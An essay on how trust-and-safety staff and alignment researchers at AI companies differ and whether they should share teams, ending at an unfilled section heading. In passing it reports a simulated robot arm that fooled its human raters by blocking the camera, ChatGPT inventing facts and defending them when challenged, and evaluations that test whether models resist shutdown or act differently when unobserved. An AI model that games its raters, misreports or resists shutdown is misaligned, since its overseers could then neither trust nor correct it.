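# Trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers in AI companies: how they differ and whether they belong together

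## Who trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers are

Companies that build large AI systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, employ two groups whose work is called safety. Trust-and-safety staff write the rules on what people may do with a product and enforce them. Alignment researchers do technical research on making AI systems try to do what their designers intend. Trust and safety developed in online marketplaces and social media companies, well before chatbots. Alignment research began with a few writers and small institutes who worried that machines more capable than humans might escape human control, and many alignment researchers still focus mainly on that danger.

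### The work of trust and safety

Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, define trust and safety as the study of how people abuse the internet to cause real harm, "often using products the way they are designed to work". Their example is a messaging app that delivers a threat. The app works as intended, and the harm comes from the message. Computer security, by contrast, deals with people who make a system do something its engineers did not intend.

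The draft textbook *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, illustrates the staff's work with an invented social media company, SnickSnack, that is about to launch short videos. (Alex Stamos was formerly Facebook's chief security officer.) A product policy manager learns of the launch and calls a review, where staff ask how abusers might use the feature. SnickSnack has already had trouble with people selling access to exploited children, so someone asks whether these sellers will now advertise by video. The written policy already covers this, but the policy team drafts new enforcement guidelines. Operations staff open queues for user reports and train thousands of reviewers. Engineers start on software to recognise such videos, knowing they lack the time and data to make it catch most of them. After the launch, users send many reports, and about 5% of those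 alleging child exploitation turn out to concern content that breaks the rules.

Then a manager doing a routine quality check notices a dozen seemingly unrelated accounts whose videos of children use identical phrases and similar locations. An investigator, who was recently an FBI analyst, finds that all the accounts came from one phone. With her own manager's permission, she reads their private messages and finds the owner discussing a price for meeting a child. A company lawyer reports the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as US law requires, and contacts the FBI, which returns with a search warrant. The investigator closes the accounts and preserves the data. At the weekly case review, the team treats the case as a failure of its own process and lists changes to its guidelines and its fake-account detector. Stamos and colleagues concede that this is how the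 process should work in theory, and that real companies have often fallen short of it.

AI companies have similar jobs, except that staff usually review conversations between one person and a model. Anthropic's department is called Safeguards, and the job advertisement *Software Engineer, Safeguards* puts "Trust & Safety" in brackets after the name. The department brings together people from policy, enforcement, product, data science, engineering and threat intelligence (tracking serious abusers and their methods), according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*. The head of threat intelligence previously built the trust-and-safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to RSA Conference's speaker profile *Jacob Klein*.

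Automated systems do much of the searching for violations at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists user reports alongside blocklists, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. Al-Sibai, in the magazine Futurism, quoted the company as saying that when someone seems to be planning to hurt others, a small team trained in the usage policies reviews the conversation and may ban the account or refer the matter to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* sets the threshold for a referral at an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, since a person may never state a target, a means or a time. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 309 government requests for user data and disclosed data in 209 of them. It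 granted one of ten emergency requests.

Much of trust-and-safety work involves ranking harms against each other. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, interviewed 47 current and former trust-and-safety professionals, most of them at manager level or above. One investigator described getting perhaps six cases in a day and having to decide which person was in most danger, whom she could help at once, and whether she was treating the accused fairly. Interviewees most often said they were motivated by a wish to protect users. An earlier study by Denyer Willis, based on 64 interviews, concluded that such staff mainly protect their companies. Shulruff and Menking's study doesn't settle the disagreement, because they recruited partly at industry events and through personal referrals, which may have favoured people who believe in the work.

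### From Prodigy to a professional association

American law at first discouraged online companies from moderating at all. In 1991 a federal court compared CompuServe, an online service that exercised no editorial control, to a newsstand, which is liable only for libels it knows or should know about. In 1995 a New York court ruled on a libel suit against Prodigy, a rival service, over messages that a user had posted. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) recounts that the court treated Prodigy as a publisher, as liable as a newspaper, because it used screening software and "Board Leaders" to remove posts that broke its guidelines. A company that moderated its boards therefore became liable for any libel it missed, a problem lawyers came to call the Moderator's Dilemma.

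Congress removed the dilemma in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act. One clause bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what others post. Another protects the service when it takes down objectionable material in good faith. The law has exceptions, notably for federal crimes and intellectual property, but it allowed companies to hire moderators without being liable for most of their mistakes.

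Whether Section 230 covers chatbots is unsettled, because it protects companies only for information provided by someone else, and a chatbot's answer is arguably the company's own. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) thought the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content, and noted that the chatbot company Character.AI had not claimed it in a lawsuit. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson's notice *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply it in generative AI cases, at least at an early stage. If that continues, trust-and-safety staff in AI companies will be protecting their employers from a kind of liability that social networks have largely escaped.

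The term "trust and safety" comes from eBay, which announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" in 1999 and in 2002 put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team to catch fraud. Hardly any technology company had a dedicated team before the early 2000s, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. That changed with social media. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), a company blog post, gave a target of 20,000 safety and security workers for that year, including 7,500 content reviewers. By December, Facebook (2018) counted around 30,000, half of them reviewers, and Wagner (2021), in *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*, reported 40,000. These totals include computer-security staff and outside contractors, so Facebook itself employed considerably fewer trust-and-safety staff.

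In June 2020, Cai, Macgillivray and colleagues announced a professional body, the Trust & Safety Professional Association, in *New organizations dedicated to online trust and safety* (2020). Its founding supporters included Facebook, Google, Twitter and Airbnb. The idea came from a series of conferences, beginning at Santa Clara University in 2018, where staff from different companies discussed their work in public. The association promised career help, guides to policy-writing and workshops on mental health, and said it would not lobby. Knittel and Menking, in *Bridging Theory & Practice*, describe platforms laying off entire teams by 2023, including Twitter after Elon Musk bought the company.

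Even so, Shulruff and Menking hold that trust and safety is arguably not yet a profession, because it requires no formal education, training or licence. They add that its status has become less clear since the association, glossaries and university courses appeared. By the same standard, alignment research would not be a profession either, since nobody needs a licence to do it. But alignment researchers can draw on the standing of computer science, with its doctorates, papers and conferences, whereas Stamos and colleagues complain that trust and safety has no single academic home.

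### The work and origins of alignment research

Alignment researchers work much like other machine-learning scientists. They start with a question, such as whether a model behaves differently when it appears that nobody is watching. They build a test, run it on several models or train a model for the purpose, read a sample of the output, rule out more ordinary explanations and write up the result for colleagues or for publication. *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026), a set of lecture slides, lists three main areas: reward modelling (teaching a system what people prefer), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can no longer easily check). Some researchers run evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities such as a model's ability to copy itself or resist shutdown. The work seldom involves a victim waiting for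 an answer, and an experiment that finds nothing wrong may leave researchers unsure whether the model is safe or the test was poor.

The best-known definition of the goal of alignment research is Paul Christiano's. He told Filan, the host of a podcast on AI risk, that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do. On his account, one AI system with the wrong aims would be like one bad employee, but he imagines a world in which machines do nearly all the important thinking, as if each human had ten bad employees, and people can no longer take the work back. Christiano guessed that the risk of failing at alignment makes humanity's future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This is one researcher's judgement, not a measurement, but it shows why someone might regard alignment as more urgent than any fraud now under way.

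For years the people who worried about this were outside the industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought the argument to a wide public in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. Their work was mostly conceptual because there were no systems worth experimenting on. In the second half of the 2010s, OpenAI and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) set up their own safety teams. Christiano has worked both inside and outside these companies. After completing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, Christiano joined OpenAI, came to run its language model alignment team, and then moved to the independent Alignment Research Center. Christiano also held a research post at Bostrom's institute and an advisory role at the funder Open Philanthropy. Former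 OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety research as a stated purpose, while OpenAI later reorganized its own teams several times.

### Techniques and dangers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the alignment technique most widely used in ordinary products. A model produces two answers to the same request, and a human rater marks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score highly, and repeat the cycle with fresh ratings. In an early demonstration from 2017, Christiano and colleagues used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Anthropic has another model do much of the rating, against a written list of principles. This spares people from reading disturbing material, but any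 gap in the principles carries over to the trained model. Both methods require someone to write down what a good answer is, and on subjects like violence or self-harm that document looks much like a content policy.

A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories, such as allowed and forbidden. AI companies use classifiers to check what users type and what models reply, and to filter training data. Abuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 messages in a million break a rule, and that a classifier catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the innocent ones. It will flag about 10,000 innocent messages along with the 99, so only about one flag in a hundred is right. Raising the threshold for flagging reduces false alarms but lets more abuse through. This is why companies use human reviewers and need people who know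 what the abuse looks like.

Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system, while misalignment is an AI system pursuing something its designers did not intend. Stamos separates them by asking who causes the harm. In deepfake fraud, a person causes it with a tool that may be working perfectly, whereas in misalignment the system itself causes it, even if no user means any harm. In a small, harmless example from the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping it, and the human raters approved. Some cases don't fit this division well. When a chatbot encourages a despairing user to self-harm, there is no abuser, and it would be a stretch to say that the system is pursuing a goal of its own, but someone at the company still has to deal with it.

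### Four communities, one phrase

Stamos tells students that "AI safety" means different things to different people, and sets out four communities that use it.

| Community | What it works on | When it expects the harm | What it wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Extinction and comparable dangers from human-level AI | In 4 to 25 years | Whether AI will kill everyone |
| AI ethics (fairness) | Biased systems and who answers for them | Already, from systems in use | Whether AI treats some groups worse than others |
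| Trust and safety | People who abuse online services, and how to stop them | Now | What harm people are doing with AI |
| Security | Attackers who target the AI system itself | Now, in daily operation | Where an attacker could break in |

Trust-and-safety staff mostly look for people who are breaking rules. Outsiders often confuse their work with AI ethics because both deal with present harms, but the harms that AI ethics researchers study can occur without an abuser. If a hiring program marks down women, for example, the remedy is to change or withdraw the program. Findings about AI ethics researchers are therefore only indirect evidence about trust-and-safety staff.

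The table is more useful for classifying questions than people. Stamos, who comes from trust and safety, adds on the same slide that this community has decades of experience with problems the AI safety field "is just discovering", which alignment researchers might dispute. The horizon of 4 to 25 years also fits poorly with current practice, since Anthropic has set up a research team to develop monitoring for both misuse and misalignment, in close collaboration with the department that maintains its user policies.

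AI companies must decide whether these groups should share a team, a boss and a career ladder. The head of a joint team would have to choose whether an engineer spends the month on a wave of fraud or on an experiment about future models. A common career ladder would judge people who close cases and people who publish papers by one standard, even if the market pays them differently. Direct evidence is scarce, and there appears to be no published survey comparing the two groups inside one company. Knittel and Menking reviewed 75 academic works on online harassment and found that researchers rarely looked at the daily work of trust-and-safety staff.

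## The case for keeping alignment research apart from content policy

Some alignment researchers would like to keep their work more separate from the rules on what a chatbot may say. The best-known statement of this view is *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* (Christiano, 2022), posted in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. Christiano told readers that their opinion of alignment shouldn't depend on how they felt about companies' decisions on model behaviour.

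### Research and decisions

Christiano defines an aligned system as one that tries to do what its designer wants, whatever that is. A company that wants a prudish chatbot and a company that wants one that writes erotica both need alignment techniques, and better techniques would give each more control. Choosing between the two kinds of chatbot is a matter of content policy. Christiano had personal views on such choices, but he did not see promoting them as part of his work as an alignment researcher. His one exception was that developers should not deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

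That danger is Christiano's main reason for doing the work. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%, "high enough to obsess over". He didn't argue for the figure in the post, but when a commenter asked for an argument, he pointed to longer essays that make the case.

Christiano counted some content failures as misalignment. He gave two examples from existing systems: ChatGPT made up facts and then defended them when challenged, and AI systems said offensive things or helped users break the law when their designers would have preferred otherwise. Trust-and-safety staff routinely handle the second kind of failure. Christiano thought researchers could usefully practise on such failures. He was especially interested in honesty, because lies will be harder to catch once people can no longer check a system's claims.

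Christiano's post distinguishes research from decisions about products, but it does not recommend separate teams. Using that distinction to justify separate teams requires a further argument. The usual arguments concern public confusion, the dilution of research by product work, and the incentives of researchers inside a company.

### Confusion

Christiano argued that companies cause confusion when they use alignment techniques to train very cautious chatbots and present the results as successes of alignment. In his account, people who find the chatbots irritating come to believe that alignment means "making AI systems inoffensive". When someone later proposes stopping the release of a dangerous system, these people take it as a demand for more inoffensive chatbots. Stephen Casper, who otherwise opposes separating existential safety from near-term work, did not dispute this concern.

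Some commenters under the post were already annoyed. One asked whether anybody still cared about extinction, or whether alignment was now about making sure that ChatGPT "doesn't oppose abortion or whatever". Christiano answered that most people working on alignment care more about long-term risks, and that even in the work on ChatGPT, honesty and helpfulness were each bigger concerns than political correctness. Another commenter said that Stability AI had delayed version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to retrain it on data without sexual images. The filter apparently also removed many harmless pictures of people. Users were angry, and the commenter knew of one who had bought a machine with four expensive processors to train models independently. But Stability AI made the change by filtering data, so users would have had the same complaint if nobody had ever done alignment research.

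If the problem is confusion about a word, the easiest remedy is to use different words, which doesn't require a company to reorganise. Stamos already does this for his students. A LessWrong commenter suggested that ChatGPT's interface should state prominently that OpenAI selected the raters who shaped the model, so that frustrated users would blame OpenAI rather than the idea of steering a model.

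Readers can misunderstand even a carefully chosen name, though. Two readers told Christiano that his own title had misled them, because they thought he was separating alignment from near-term alignment problems. Separating the teams would probably reduce confusion less than a better title would, since a user whose request is refused doesn't know which department wrote the rule. It would help mainly where a joint department speaks to the public under one name, and there the company could instead give each group its own spokesperson.

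Some critics of alignment are not confused about what it is. One commenter reasoned that an AI aligned to its developers, who did not share the commenter's values, would certainly not do what the commenter wanted, while a misaligned one might. Another worried that a few developers could train the same ideology into all their models and gain enormous cultural power. Christiano replied that this would probably be illegal if it put the companies' preferences ahead of their customers', and would in any case make the companies a political target. He thought it was more likely to happen as a move by the dominant side in a wider political conflict. He wrote that people who feared it should oppose AI development itself "rather than hoping that no one can control AI".

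That is a reasonable answer to someone who wants uncontrollable machines. Giving it also means conceding that alignment makes a company's content policy easier to enforce, so opponents of the policy have some reason to dislike the research, even if the terminology improves.

### The backlash

A backlash did come, although only part of it fits Christiano's prediction. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay against AI "doomers". Andreessen (2023) treated the "AI safety expert", the "AI ethicist" and the "AI risk researcher" as members of one profession, "paid to be doomers". Fortune (2023) quoted his complaint about "partisan social engineers" and his warning not to let "the thought police suppress A.I." This looks very much like the conflation that Christiano feared.

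But the essay covers whether AI will kill everyone and whether it will ruin society under separate headings. Andreessen rejects the first danger for reasons unrelated to censorship, arguing that AI is mathematics and code, isn't alive, and so has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. He distinguished the two concerns and dismissed both. That October he published a manifesto that listed "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among its targets. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) pointed out that he sat on the board of Meta, which employs a large trust-and-safety workforce.

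Andreessen's later remarks come closer to real conflation. In a passage that Mind Matters reproduced, he described the Biden administration's approach as tight control of AI by the government or its "adjuncts" to prevent hate speech and misinformation, "which is to say it has to be completely politically controlled". On this account, regulating AI means regulating speech. Judd Rosenblatt, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk post, thought the worst outcome would be for people to conflate AI safety with "woke" causes and for Republicans who might otherwise have led on extinction risk to turn against AI safety.

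After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, the attack became government policy. That July he signed an executive order against "woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only language models meeting standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order covers what models say, not research on loss of control. Trust and safety fared worse. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* describes how Meta, hoping to please Trump, added exceptions to its speech rules that protected hate speech against women, immigrants and transgender people. Its writer had waited more than half a year for a single leader in the field to object in public.

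This gives alignment researchers a selfish reason to keep their distance, since a shared department could have suffered politically along with trust and safety. But distance might not have protected them. People who campaign on catastrophic risk have made their own enemies, mostly by asking for regulation. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that in 2024 some venture capital firms spread a rumour that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would send startup founders to jail. The Brookings Institution called the rumour a misrepresentation, but the governor still vetoed the bill. A founder who fears prison or a lost market has a motive to fight a safety bill, whatever he thinks of content policy. By the time of the article, after moves against critics by OpenAI and the White House adviser David Sacks, many leaders of AI safety nonprofits would speak to TechCrunch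 only anonymously, for fear of retaliation.

Christiano was therefore right that people would come to resent restrictions on AI as political censorship. His conclusion that this resentment would weaken efforts to prevent extinction is much harder to establish, because the fight over regulation would have reduced support for those efforts anyway.

### Dilution

The dilution argument is that a manager in charge of both kinds of work will keep borrowing alignment researchers for product emergencies, because they know how to change a model's behaviour. When a chatbot helps a fraudster, the company hears from a victim, a journalist and perhaps a regulator, while delaying an experiment on whether some future model might deceive its overseers brings no such complaints. Suppose a company has ten alignment researchers and asks three of them to help with each of eight product launches a year, for six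 weeks at a time. That takes 144 of about 480 working weeks, or 30% of the team's year, though no single request looks unreasonable.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports the same fear about legislation. People in the AI safety community have long worried that attention to ordinary people's concerns would come at the expense of extinction risk, and might push it out of legislation altogether. The article argues instead that voters who worry about lost jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance may come to care about loss of control through those concerns. Similarly, a researcher inside a company might learn something about deception from a failure in a live product, which is roughly what Christiano hoped for when he recommended existing systems as a testing ground. So the time alignment researchers spend on product problems is not always lost to alignment, and the argument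 for separation is weaker for researchers whose experiments resemble those problems than for those who study systems that do not exist yet.

Testimony from inside companies is mostly about products in general. When Jan Leike resigned as head of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was complaining about the company's priorities, which doesn't show that content moderation had taken up his researchers' time.

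To avoid being diluted by content policy work, alignment research needs protected time, money and computing power. A separate team is one way to protect them, because its manager has no fraud queue to staff. But a joint department could also reserve a fixed share of its budget for research on catastrophic risk, and a company can still give a separate team too few processors. The wording of the company's promise matters more than the organization chart. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that was to work on controlling systems much smarter than people, and committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work. A year later, in a letter answering questions about its safety practices, OpenAI described this as a commitment to AI safety, which a company could fulfill by running abuse classifiers on customers' conversations.

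### Incentives

The incentives argument is the harshest of the three. Executives may doubt that AI will escape human control, but they understand why an embarrassing screenshot is bad for the company. An alignment researcher who wants a say over launches can therefore gain influence by preventing embarrassments and presenting this work as protection from catastrophe. The company then comes to believe that a model is safe because it is polite.

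In a LessWrong discussion about why people equate safety with corporate censorship, one commenter accused people who worry about extinction of deliberately blurring the two to win political support on the left. As one example, the commenter claimed that safety people at OpenAI had equivocated between brand safety and existential safety because it "got them more influence within the organization". The commenter named nobody and gave no link for the claim, but offered to find sources.

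Another participant guessed that similar teams did both alignment research and content policy, because Anthropic's model Claude would refuse to tell a sexy story and refuse to explain how to make a plague, and would give the same justification for both. Someone replied that teams concerned about extinction did develop RLHF, but that the people who work on "trust and safety" at AI companies, and do the detailed work of restricting content, are mostly different. The participant then added a note to the original comment conceding that some of it might be wrong. The reply was also an impression ("My sense is"), given without evidence.

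If the accusation and the reply are both correct, researchers at OpenAI blurred brand safety with existential safety even though other people were doing the moderation. This suggests that separate teams don't reliably prevent such blurring. A separate alignment team still needs influence, and if it has nothing else that executives want, it may be more tempted to seek that influence by tying its work to a product problem.

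A third commenter had a kinder explanation. Researchers cannot run an experiment on human extinction, so they test something similar in a small model and open the paper with the long-term danger. Other academics know how to discount this, much as psychologists know that a study of 20 undergraduates won't explain the human mind, but executives and customers may not know to discount it.

On either explanation, the remedy is to make people say which harm a measure prevents and how they know. Christiano sketched such a test when a commenter asked how he would judge whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, might kill everyone. He would first check whether the model could take over if it tried, and then whether its training might lead it to try. If both seemed plausible, the developer would have to explain which experiments made it confident that the model wouldn't, and how well those experiments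 would detect the problem. A low rate of offensive answers would be almost no evidence that the model was safe in this sense. Separate teams would help most in a company where one executive reports on "safety" as a whole, since that person can always show progress on whichever half is easier to measure.

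## The case for giving trust and safety its own standing

Christiano worried that content policy might damage alignment research. Some people in trust and safety have the reverse worry, that investigators and policy writers who report to researchers will end up short of money, attention and authority. Nobody seems to have argued this at length, as Christiano did for his side. The premises are scattered across a talk, some essays and a few interview studies, and several of the people who supply them want the two groups to work more closely together.

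### Harms happening now

Willner (2024) makes the complaint about neglected harms most directly in *moderating AI and moderating with AI*, a talk he gave after leaving OpenAI, where he had been head of trust and safety. When a listener asked what policymakers should worry about less, he replied that people had discussed biological risk and similar issues a lot. He didn't call these unimportant, but he thought people had "missed the boat a little bit" on shorter-term content problems, especially in images and video. He said open image models, which anyone can download, could generate large amounts of child sexual abuse imagery and were very hard to control. He thought regulators should find this an easy subject, since people still widely agree that such abuse is wrong.

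Willner was criticising regulators, but his example also bears on how AI companies organise their staff. Once a company has released an open model, its trust-and-safety staff cannot see what people do with it or ban anyone from using it. They have to prevent abuse beforehand, by removing pornography from the training data or delaying the release, which requires some authority over the people who build the model.

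Published research has a similar gap. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with areas they considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Eight company papers covered misinformation. Six covered behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, but none looked at addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots. Four papers in the whole database, including the university papers, were about moderation and filtering. Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on commercial incentives and an "x-risk" (existential risk) ideology that treats the model itself as the source of danger.

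The 4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety, and the universities' share was only 6%. Trust-and-safety teams also have good reason not to publish, since a paper on how a filter works would help people get around it. Strauss and colleagues complain that when companies disclose risks, they focus on malicious users and leave out harms from their own commercial decisions. Trust and safety deals mainly with malicious users, so if they are right, companies are paying attention to at least that part of its work.

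### Two decades of practice

Former social media staff often say AI companies are repeating old mistakes. In *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team compares the job to "speed-running" fifteen years of moderation decisions. Vykhrest (2025) draws on her experience at TikTok and Rockstar Games to make a similar case in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, an essay for Tech Policy Press. Social media companies tolerated years of Islamic State propaganda before they set up a formal way to share the digital fingerprints of terrorist content. They also learned that adding safety after a launch costs far more than designing it in. Vykhrest sees the same pattern in Meta's leaked policy that let chatbots have romantic conversations with children, which she thinks was a foreseeable failure.

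In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, another Tech Policy Press essay, Carozza and Nossel (2025) call chatbots' content policies "paper-thin". Meta publishes roughly 80 pages of rules for its social networks and just over three for its AI. OpenAI's guidelines ran to just over 1,000 words. Both writers sit on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, so they have an interest in recommending what the board does. The length of published rules is also weak evidence about the unpublished guidelines that staff work from. More usefully, they want someone whom a chatbot has defamed to be able to object, get an answer and, in severe cases, reach a human being. Social media companies have had to build such appeals systems, and a research team would have little reason to think of one.

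Part of that experience is of failure, though. Willner told his audience that the field is bad at its core task of sorting content consistently. Some of its best tools also don't carry over to chatbots. The former Meta employee recalls that a misinformation classifier might barely use the content of a post and rely instead on how quickly, and in what pattern, people reshared it, but private conversations with a chatbot aren't reshared. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* concludes that most safety investment should go into training the model, which is researchers' work. If so, trust-and-safety staff need a say in training, which a department of their own will not necessarily give them.

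### What companies reward

The claim that technology companies reward novelty over enforcement has better support. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on six workshops held over Zoom in June and July 2022. The 33 participants included current and former staff of Meta, Twitter, Google and Discord, along with academics, people from nonprofits and a journalist. Together they had 230 years of experience with content moderation. In groups of four to seven, they listed the obstacles to moderating well at scale, and each chose the three most important. They then worked in pairs to map how moderation operates now, and redrew the maps as if resources were unlimited. Finally, each group sorted its proposals by whether companies could achieve them in one, five or ten years. Blackwell coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

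Participants agreed on much of what good moderation requires, including consistent rules, attention to context and a way to appeal. They also described employers who would not pay for it. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that in Facebook's performance reviews "baseline work isn't valued as much as flashy projects". Her example was dealing with the outsourcing sites that review posts, which was slow and gruelling. Performance reviewers valued new features and large engineering projects, so people dropped the rest. Jan Smole, who had worked at Facebook and TikTok, said that companies treated content moderation like catering and housekeeping, as work that someone has to do but nobody thinks is important. Another participant pointed out that a team can easily report how many posts it took down, but not how many problems it prevented.

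The same thing could happen in an AI company where researchers set the standard, because research careers depend on new results and an investigator who closes hundreds of similar romance scam cases may produce none. But this extrapolates from workshops held before ChatGPT existed, in which the moderators were competing for money and praise with product engineers and growth teams. Blackwell, who works in trust and safety at Mozilla, approached industry participants she already knew because talking to a researcher could put their jobs at risk. People with a grievance may also have been more eager to take part.

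If the participants were right, social media companies undervalued this work even though no alignment researchers were in charge of it. Having a separate department didn't protect the work from executives either. Del Harvey, a former vice president of trust and safety at Twitter, recalled that the company once replaced its Block feature with Mute after the chief executive's friends told him nobody needed Block. Harvey thought the change was a terrible idea. Twitter reversed it after about six hours.

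### Where the money went

Alice, a company that sells safety services to technology firms, claims that budgets have already moved away from trust and safety. It says that in early 2023 a manager at a large multinational had set aside money for generative AI safety, then found that her employer had given the job to a new Responsible AI department. Her budget and headcount shrank dramatically. Alice claims to have seen this happen to many trust-and-safety leaders since.

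This story still needs checking. Alice names no person, company or sum, it sells to both kinds of team, and no published budget appears to confirm the account. The manager lost her funding during a wave of layoffs, which may have cost her some of it anyway. The department that gained was also not made up of alignment researchers. Alice describes people with a Responsible AI background as experts mainly in fairness and bias, so this would be a loss to AI ethics. Alice also mentions an opposite case, in which a large platform was forming a team inside its trust-and-safety department to find weaknesses in the whole company's AI models by attacking them.

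There are simpler explanations for the field's decline. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, blames both layoffs after the pandemic stock boom and a long campaign by the American right accusing platforms of censorship. Executives began to treat trust and safety as a cost, and investors didn't punish them for it: Meta's shares hit a record high after it relaxed its hate speech rules in January 2025. Jackson also describes University of Washington interviews with twenty people in the field, one of whom suspected companies of testing "how little moderation they can do". Citron and Waldman, in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, think the field is surviving as a compliance function, in which paperwork has replaced efforts to make products safer.

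A new reporting line would do little about any of this. Jackson's one guess connecting the decline to AI is that companies now milk their social networks for cash to pay for AI development. Even then, the money would go to AI as a whole, and alignment research would be only one of the recipients.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The complaint about neglect rests on a theory that people who hear a lot about extinction will care less about fraud or bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this theory in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons recruited between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.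 The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed relative to the control group.

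| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

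A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold of 0.05 about three would pass by chance even if all were false. Only one of the seven changes is negative, a drop of 0.42 in May. Its p-value is just above the threshold, and the drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, participants in every group also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

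This is good evidence against the simple version of the theory, at least for people who have just read a few headlines. It is much weaker evidence about companies. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a company that hires another alignment researcher has less money left for an investigator. The experiments also measured the public's concern, while safety budgets depend on a few executives who have heard arguments about extinction for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Budgets and headcounts for both groups over several years would be a better test, but companies do not publish them.

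### Independence and isolation

A team with its own standing can also become isolated. Alice describes a small group of investigators and moderators whose company asked them to advise on the safety of a new AI model. The group didn't understand the basics, and it bought services and committed to projects that it couldn't judge. It also refused to put the company's AI safety team in touch with the vendors it had hired, because it feared being cut out. The company eventually removed the group from the project. This story is anonymous, like the one about budgets, but Blackwell's participants described similar barriers under their own names. Sarah T. Roberts, an academic who had worked at Twitter, said that engineers typically build moderation tools with very little input from moderators.

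Practitioners who want more authority therefore often ask to work within product development. *Trust and Safety*, another interview study, reports that staff lack the visibility, resources and authority to do their jobs properly, and recommends embedding the function in product design. Vykhrest wants specialists on the teams that build AI systems, such as child development experts for products children will use, and complains that people in trust and safety and AI safety hold parallel conversations. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) is more optimistic and describes practitioners from the two fields as "deeply engaged with each other". It cites the many AI sessions at TrustCon, the profession's main conference, although the people who attend them are probably the ones who already cooperate.

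Like alignment research, trust and safety can be protected without a separate department. A head of trust and safety could share a department with alignment researchers and still have the power to delay a launch and promotion rules that reward enforcement. Alice once asked a senior trust-and-safety executive at a large corporation for an introduction to its AI safety team, and he did not know where in the company it was.

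## The case for treating the two as one field

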